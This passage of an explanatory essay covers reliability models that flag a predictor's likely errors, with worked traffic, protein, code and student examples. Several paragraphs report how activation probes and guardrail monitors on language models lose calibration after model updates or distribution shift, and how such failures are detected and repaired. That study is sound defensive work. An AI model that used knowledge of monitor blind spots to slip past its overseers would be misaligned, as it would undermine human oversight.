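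The two methods highlighted almost the same amount of code, 203 and 205 characters over the three tasks. But one programmer recalled highlights from Codex's probabilities on every second or third line and said "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". The edit model put most of its highlights in the worst of the three solutions and almost none in the others. So the number of warnings matters less than whether they stand out where there is a problem. Rarity matters much less when a program acts on the warning. According to Sarti and Cazals, 30% to 40% of residues have low confidence in the organisms whose proteins AlphaFold has predicted in full. Software that trims these residues can handle that many without difficulty.

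The third condition can make even an accurate flag harmful. Suppose a system flags a share $q$ of its predictions, and a share $p$ of the flagged ones are misses. Users heed a flag with probability $u$ and then turn to an alternative that is right with probability $a$ on those same cases. The share of decisions that turn out right changes by

$$q\,u\,\big(a-(1-p)\big).$$

The invented traffic service flags the 20% of forecasts made after an accident, and 35% of those are right. If drivers heed half the flags and switch to another service that is right 50% of the time after accidents, their overall accuracy rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.35), or 1.5 percentage points. If the other service is right only 30% of the time, their accuracy falls by half a point, even though the warning is perfectly accurate. The Australian flags have the same problem, because weather that makes one forecast wrong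 often makes the other wrong too.

People can respond to a warning even without another prediction to use instead. A driver can leave earlier, a physician can call an interpreter, and a biologist can run an experiment. But they have to know what to do. One programmer liked the edit model's highlights but complained, "I do not know if I need to delete it or add something". On average, the programmers rated these highlights 3.92 out of 7 for usefulness, about neutral.

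### Trusting what has no flag

Flagging some predictions also changes how people treat the rest. Suppose users of the invented service can check a forecast by phoning a friend on the road, and checking always reveals whether the forecast is a miss. Without flags, they check 40 of every 100 forecasts at random and find 10 of the 25 misses. With flags, they check all 20 flagged forecasts but only a tenth of the other 80. The table compares the service's good flag with a weak one, for which only 6 of the 20 flagged forecasts are misses.

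| | Checks | Misses found by checking flagged forecasts | Misses found by checking others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 40 | – | 10 | 10 |
| Good flag | 28 | 13 | 1.2 | 14.2 |
| Weak flag | 28 | 6 | 1.9 | 7.9 |
| Weak flag, 40 checks | 40 | 6 | 4.8 | 10.8 |

Forecasts with the weak flag have a miss rate of 30%, compared with about 24% for the others. But users find fewer misses than they would with no flags, because they have nearly stopped checking the unflagged forecasts, which include 19 of the 25 misses. If they kept making 40 checks, even the weak flag would help a little.

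Many of AlphaFold's large errors can fall in the regions it marks as most reliable. In Terwilliger and colleagues' sample, 86% of residues scored above 90, the range shown in dark blue. Each of these residues was less likely to be wrong than one with a lower score, but 10% were still off by more than 2 Å, and together they made up about two-thirds of all the large errors. That share would be much lower for human proteins as a whole, where only 36% of residues score above 90. About 7% of the side chains in the confident regions clearly conflicted with the experimental data, and the rate was the same for the residues of most interest to biologists, those singled out in their publications.

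There is some evidence that displays make people check less. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group without scores, and clicked fewer links. The researchers suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere, but they were no more accurate than people without the diagram. They still searched more often when the AI was wrong (34%) than when it was right (16%), a difference that the group without scores didn't clearly show.

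The programming experiment gives no sign that highlights made programmers neglect the unhighlighted code. Programmers with the edit model's highlights left 87.1% of the unhighlighted code unchanged, while programmers with no highlights left 79.3% of all the code unchanged. But the second figure includes the faulty pieces that the edit model would have marked, which the published percentages imply were about 23% of the code. Without those pieces, programmers with no highlights also left about 87% unchanged.

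The results on the base 7 task are less reassuring. Deleting the highlighted 0 made the program pass every test the programmers could run, but it still failed on one unusual input. Three of the nine programmers with the edit model's highlights submitted that incomplete correction, compared with two of eleven with no highlights and three of ten with the other kind. These proportions are too similar to show that the highlights caused the mistake. But the three with the edit model's highlights submitted sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, perhaps because they took the absence of further highlights as a sign that they had finished.

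Designers can reduce this risk by showing that unmarked outputs can also be wrong. AlphaFold colors every residue, so even dark blue corresponds to a stated level of accuracy that users can look up and test. A system that uses flags could publish how often its unflagged predictions are wrong. Users of the invented service would learn that about one unflagged forecast in seven is wrong, which might persuade them to keep phoning their friends.

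### Trust and decisions

People's opinions of a warning are a poor guide to its effect. The physicians rated their confidence in using their aid in a clinic at an average of 2.6 out of 5 for quality labels and 1.6 for backtranslation, although backtranslation had been far better at catching dangerous errors. They most wanted quality estimates to give a simple indicator of whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and error categories relevant to medicine. The first is the kind of verdict that misled people in *To Believe or Not To Believe*.

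The programmers' rankings mostly reflected how good Codex's solution was. One programmer ranked the version with the edit model's highlights "dead last by a long shot" and preferred the version whose code had worked. The informal praise for JamBayes's question marks may likewise have reflected how drivers felt about the traffic forecasts.

Trust can also stay the same while behavior changes. Villavicencio and colleagues found that people's confidence in the AI's answers did not differ significantly between displays, yet the shaded words raised agreement and the step-by-step scores reduced searching. The step-by-step scores also lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, from 4.25 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. Participants were wrong about a third of the time, so this drop was probably an improvement, though it might count against the display in a satisfaction survey.

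Even text without useful content can raise confidence. Lukassen and colleagues gave their language-model readers a placebo text with no real explanation, and found that the mere presence of text accounted for the increase in stated confidence. The placebo would have looked successful in an experiment that measured only trust. A better experiment would show one group the predictions with warnings and another group the same predictions without them, then count wrong decisions separately for flagged and unflagged predictions.

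## When does the reliability model itself fail?

A reliability model can be wrong for the same reasons as its base predictor. It can also be wrong because its tags are out of date, incomplete or altered by its own warnings.

### Situations missing from the case library

The decision tree learned from eight jams gives a 17% risk to any jam without an accident. It would still give such a jam 17% on the first snowy day, because it must assign every new case to one of its three endpoints. The figure doesn't show that the library contains no jams in snow. The snow is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the training cases and later ones.

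Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, measured how distribution shift affects several error predictors. Two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged whether each program was correct. Software tests showed which verdicts were right. The team trained probes on the models' activations to predict whether a verdict was right, and compared the probes with the model's own confidence in the verdict. The problems came from two collections, one of programming contest problems and one of practical tasks that use software libraries. The table gives AUROC.

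| Predictor | Trained and tested on contests | Trained on contests, tested on practical tasks | Trained and tested on practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, own confidence | 0.672 | 0.552 | 0.555 |
| Qwen3-Coder, probe | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.639 |
| gpt-oss, own confidence | 0.569 | 0.598 | 0.597 |
| gpt-oss, probe | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.507 |

The gpt-oss probe fell from 0.829 to slightly below chance on the practical tasks. But a probe trained on those tasks scored only 0.507, so the verdicts were hard to predict even without a shift. The Qwen3-Coder result is clearer evidence that the shift does harm. Its probe scored 0.639 on practical tasks when trained on them and 0.480 when trained on contests, so training on the wrong data lowered its score by about 0.16.

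Changing the programming language hurt performance less. When the team trained the Qwen3-Coder probe on one of Python, C++ and Java and tested it on another, its AUROC fell from 0.761 to 0.668, still above the 0.643 for the model's own confidence. A probe restricted to six activation directions that control the verdict fell only from 0.758 to 0.728. This restriction did not help significantly on gpt-oss.

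Probes that predicted whether the program itself was correct transferred better between the collections, largely because they had learned which problems the language model tends to fail. They were much worse at choosing between two programs for the same problem.

Some trained predictors still work when the data shifts. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a frozen probe still predicted errors better than the model's own confidence on all six language models tested when the vocabulary or the distracting text changed. *CorrectGuard* (2026) predicts the errors of security filters on datasets left out of training. Its methods that put past cases in a language model's prompt were 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate than always trusting the filter. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), correctness probes tested on new datasets kept 81% of their lead over always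 giving the same answer for a Llama model, but lost all of it for Gemma and Qwen models.

Thresholds can also fail on new data. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) uses a probe to decide whether a model has watched enough of a video to answer a question. On a new benchmark, the probe's accuracy was 14% at its old threshold and 87% at a new one chosen with labels from that benchmark. The two figures add up to about 100%, so at the new threshold the probe may just be giving the more common answer nearly every time.

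### A third model for the second model's errors

Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2020) observed in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance* that models which predict another model's accuracy are often surprisingly good on familiar data but unreliable on data unlike it. They trained a third model to estimate how far off these accuracy predictions might be.

The system uses three models. The first is the base predictor, which classifies cases, such as loans that borrowers will either repay or default on. The second is a reliability model, whose estimates are averaged over a batch to give the predicted accuracy. The third puts a margin around that average. If the predicted accuracy is 85% and the margin is 4 points, the true accuracy should probably lie between 81% and 89%.

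The third model needs examples of the second one going wrong, so the team simulated them. They split a dataset by one feature, such as a loan's interest rate, and put the two parts into the training data and the later batch in opposite proportions. For example, low-rate loans might make up 90% of the training data and 10% of the batch. Most of the 15 datasets supplied 300 such scenarios each. The team always tested the third model on a dataset it had not been trained on. In a further test, the simulation removed 50% to 70% of cases based on their similarity to a randomly chosen case.

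On the loan data, the second model predicted accuracy very well until the two mixtures were almost opposite. Across all datasets, its average error was 3.8 percentage points when the mixture changed by feature and 2.8 when it changed by similarity.

To compare margins, the team used a cost that penalizes both narrow and wide ones:

$$\text{cost}=\alpha\,\max(\delta-u,0)+(1-\alpha)\,\max(u-\delta,0).$$

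Here $\delta$ is the actual error in the predicted accuracy, $u$ is the margin, and $\alpha$ sets how much more a margin is penalized for being too narrow than too wide. With $\alpha=0.9$ and an error of 5 points, the penalty is 1.8 for a margin of 3 and 0.2 for a margin of 7. The table shows the average penalty over values of $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Source of the margin | Mixture changed by feature | Mixture changed by similarity |
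|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the batch average | 2.41 | 1.75 |
| Repeated resampling of the batch | 1.89 | 1.29 |
| One fixed margin, set on simulated shifts | 1.83 | 1.16 |
| Third model | 1.33 | 0.97 |

The third model had the lowest cost in both tests. But a single fixed margin also beat the two statistical methods, which ignore shifts, so part of the benefit came simply from training on shifts. The third model's most informative inputs came from classifiers trained to distinguish the new batch from the old test cases, since a classifier's success at this means the batch is unfamiliar.

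A third model can also encounter a kind of shift that was absent from its training, which seems to call for a fourth. Both simulations changed the mixture of cases but not the relation between inputs and outcomes. If a city retimes its traffic lights, for example, jams that look familiar may last longer, and no model can detect this from the inputs. Each added model also has fewer examples to learn from, since the second gets a tag for every prediction while the third gets one example from each whole scenario.

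The regress of models checking other models can stop at a measurement. An engineer who checks 200 randomly chosen recent forecasts against their outcomes can estimate a miss rate of 15% with a standard error of about 2.5 points, without trusting any of the models. A third model is most useful before those outcomes are known.

### A base predictor that has changed

Suppose an engineer improves the traffic service so that it handles accidents well. The old tags still record many misses after accidents, so the reliability model keeps flagging forecasts that are now good.

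Average accuracy can hide how many tags are out of date after an update. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, gave 3,000 exam questions to Qwen2.5 and its successor, Qwen3, which had to answer without reasoning first. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but Qwen3 got 365 (29.3%) of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly wrong. These figures imply that Qwen3 also corrected about 428 of Qwen2.5's mistakes, so about a quarter of all the tags had changed. On school mathematics problems, which both models mostly got right, only 2.6% of Qwen2.5's correct answers turned wrong.

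An update to the base model can also make a threshold inaccurate while barely changing how well the predictor ranks cases. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes that flag harmful requests to a language model. These aren't reliability models, but they depend on the base model's activations in the same way. The researchers set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless requests, then replaced the base model with a later version and left the probe unchanged. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC, which measures ranking quality, never changed by more than 0.006.

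A uniform shift in the scores would have this effect. If the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve, 1% of them exceed a threshold set 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update then raises every score, harmful or harmless, by 1.3 standard deviations, about 15% of harmless requests exceed that threshold, but the ranking of requests stays the same.

In the nine comparisons of the first phase, Shire and Kim restored the false-alarm rate by resetting the threshold on stored harmless requests. They needed no new labels, because a harmless request is still harmless after an update. A reliability model does need new tags, because a prediction that was a hit before the update may be a miss after it.

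New tags for forecasts are easy to produce if the library holds the actual outcomes. The engineer runs the new predictor on the stored inputs and compares its forecasts with the recorded durations. This doesn't work if the library holds only "hit" and "miss". Free-text answers need grading again. If the new predictor trained on the stored cases, the engineer needs out-of-fold labels.

### Too few misses

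As the base predictor improves, its reliability model has fewer misses to learn from. At a miss rate of 25%, a service collects 100 misses in 400 forecasts, but at 2% it needs 5,000 forecasts to collect the same number.

A group with no recorded misses can still be risky. Suppose the library has 50 forecasts made in snow, all of them hits. If the true miss rate were 6%, 50 hits in a row would still happen about one time in twenty.

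Test results are also unstable when there are few errors to predict. Sheng and Lu had only 10 to 17 newly wrong answers per update on one set of programming problems. For an update of Google's Gemma model, using the new version's low confidence directly as a sign of risk gave an AUROC of 0.61. When regressions had to learn from part of the data whether low or high confidence meant risk, the AUROC was 0.42. With only 17 errors among 67 programs, some of the regressions probably learned that high confidence meant risk.

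Even a fair test leaves wide uncertainty. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.75 measured on 12 misses and 103 hits has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.58 to 0.92. Engineers can keep the reliability model small and pool the records of similar bottlenecks, though pooling may blur real differences between the bottlenecks.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Some outcomes take years to observe. Elder and colleagues left out loans that had no final outcome yet, which is convenient but can distort the miss rate.

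Suppose a bank makes 1,000 three-year loans and its base predictor predicts that all will be repaid. Eventually 100 borrowers will default, spread evenly over the three years. After one year, 33 have defaulted and 100 have repaid early. If the bank counts only these finished loans, 33 of 133 predictions (25%) were wrong, although the final error rate will be 10%. The early rate is higher because a default can end a loan at any time, while most borrowers finish repaying only after three years.

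Using only loans old enough to have finished fixes this, but the library then reflects the economy, and perhaps the base predictor, of three years ago.

With traffic forecasts, an engineer can tag some misses before the jam ends. If a jam was forecast to clear at 5:00 and is still there at 5:16, the forecast is already a miss. An engineer who waits for jams to end before tagging them will leave out the longest ones, whose forecasts are often misses.

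Other outcomes are never observed. A bank doesn't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a drone that turns away from a doubtful path doesn't record whether the path was clear. Collecting more data of the same kind won't supply these missing outcomes.

### Warnings that change the record

Predictions can change the outcomes that later serve as tags. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an invented first-year mathematics student who spends little time on the course videos because the material is too hard. The base predictor has learned from well-prepared students, for whom little viewing time was a sign of success, so it confidently predicts a pass. The teaching staff have limited time and therefore help other students, and this student fails.

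In the opposite case, acting on a correct prediction makes it look wrong. Suppose a system predicts that 100 students will fail, and 80 of them would do so without help. Tutoring rescues half of those 80. The record shows 40 failures and 60 passes, so the predictions appear wrong 60% of the time instead of 20%. A reliability model trained on this record would flag similar predictions as likely wrong the next year. If the staff then withheld tutoring, more students would fail.

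Recording who received help is the first step toward a remedy. A service can also hide a randomly chosen 5% of its warnings and give each of those cases twenty times the weight in training, so that they represent how all the cases would have turned out without a warning. Hiding warnings may be acceptable for a traffic icon, but it is much harder to justify for a student or a patient. A lottery for scarce tutoring places would provide similar data, however.

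### Confident errors that neither model recognizes

Galici and colleagues also measured how often predictions about students are both confident and wrong. They used activity records from six courses at a European university. Three were taught partly in class, and three were open online courses with thousands of students each. Two base predictors, a random forest and a neural network, estimated each student's probability of failing from 45 measures of behavior, such as how often the student paused a video. The team called a prediction confident if this probability was at most 25% or at least 75%.

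Confident errors occurred in both kinds of course and were more common in the classroom courses, where online activity is a small part of a student's work. The neural network made more of them than the random forest, though the two were about equally accurate. In an online course with 15,394 students, a 2% rate would affect more than 300 people.

The researchers argue against training a second model to find these errors. They reason that the errors arise because both models lack the same information, and that if the second model could find them, its knowledge could improve the first model directly. Like Gollakota and colleagues' theorem, this argument holds only if the second model has no extra information, such as the results of an entrance test in mathematics.

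Their supporting experiment is weak. They coded confident hits as 0, uncertain predictions as 1 and confident misses as 2, then tried to predict this number with a linear formula. The fit was often poor, but the coding treats an uncertain prediction as halfway between a confident hit and a confident miss, so a model trained directly on hits and misses might have done better.

The team also surveyed instructors online. They wrote to 1,721 people who had recently published papers at education conferences, and 112 replied. After seeing an example of a pass-or-fail prediction, 73% said they would not trust such predictions in their classroom. The team then explained confident errors and described alerts that would mark students whose predictions were at risk of them. With the alerts, 82% agreed that they would feel more assisted, and 79% disagreed that they would trust the predictions less. About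 62% still wouldn't rely on a prediction as much as on a colleague's recommendation.

The study asked about imaginary alerts and had no working detector. Respondents had no neutral option, and disagreeing that they would have "less trust" doesn't mean they would have more. The education researchers surveyed liked the idea, but their answers can't show whether real alerts would help teachers find the right students.

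The most direct remedy is to check a random sample of the confident predictions. If 4% of them are wrong, checking 100 will find about four errors, and a teacher who knows the students involved may see what information was missing.

### How well the safeguards work

JamBayes showed question marks only if its reliability models had proved accurate in earlier tests. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) applies a stricter version of this check to robots. Before a failure detector goes into use, a calibration step looks for an alarm threshold that meets a requested false-alarm rate and a minimum rate of early detection. In 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the requested rate, the data couldn't support such a threshold, so the method supplied none. This keeps inadequate detectors out of use, but a detector that passes can still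 fail later, because the mathematical guarantee no longer holds when the robot meets new kinds of task.

Testing on later periods is a better guide to future performance, but it covers only changes that have already happened. A reliability model trained on data up to August and tested in September has not yet been trained or tested on snow. Artificial changes to the data can extend the test. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* uses 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths each, along with a separately collected set of photographs.

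A separate alarm for unfamiliar inputs could have caught the snowy day, but many unfamiliar inputs are harmless. Shire and Kim found a similar problem when they looked for updates that had at least doubled or halved a probe's false-alarm rate. A general test for any change in the scores caught most of these updates, but also flagged 46% of the others. A check that estimated the false-alarm rate at the working threshold caught 92% of the damaging updates and flagged only 10% of the others. A rule based on AUROC caught 2% of the damaging updates. An alarm should therefore measure the quantity the system depends on. No alarm based on inputs can detect the retimed traffic lights or the struggling student, because their inputs look ordinary.

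Retraining the reliability model after every change to the base predictor is safest but not always necessary. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that storing a model's numbers at lower precision left most frozen probes usable, while further training often made them unreliable. It recommends testing probes after any change to the model's weights, trying a repair that needs no labels, and retraining those that still fail.

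Users of a closed language model may not know that it has changed, but rerunning a fixed set of questions each day would reveal many updates. Until new tags are ready, a correctness model trained on several language models' records is a reasonable substitute. Xiao and colleagues built one that also ranked answers well for a language model whose records were not in its training data. Alternatively, the service could hide its flags until the retrained reliability model passes its test, as long as it tells users that no reliability estimate is available.
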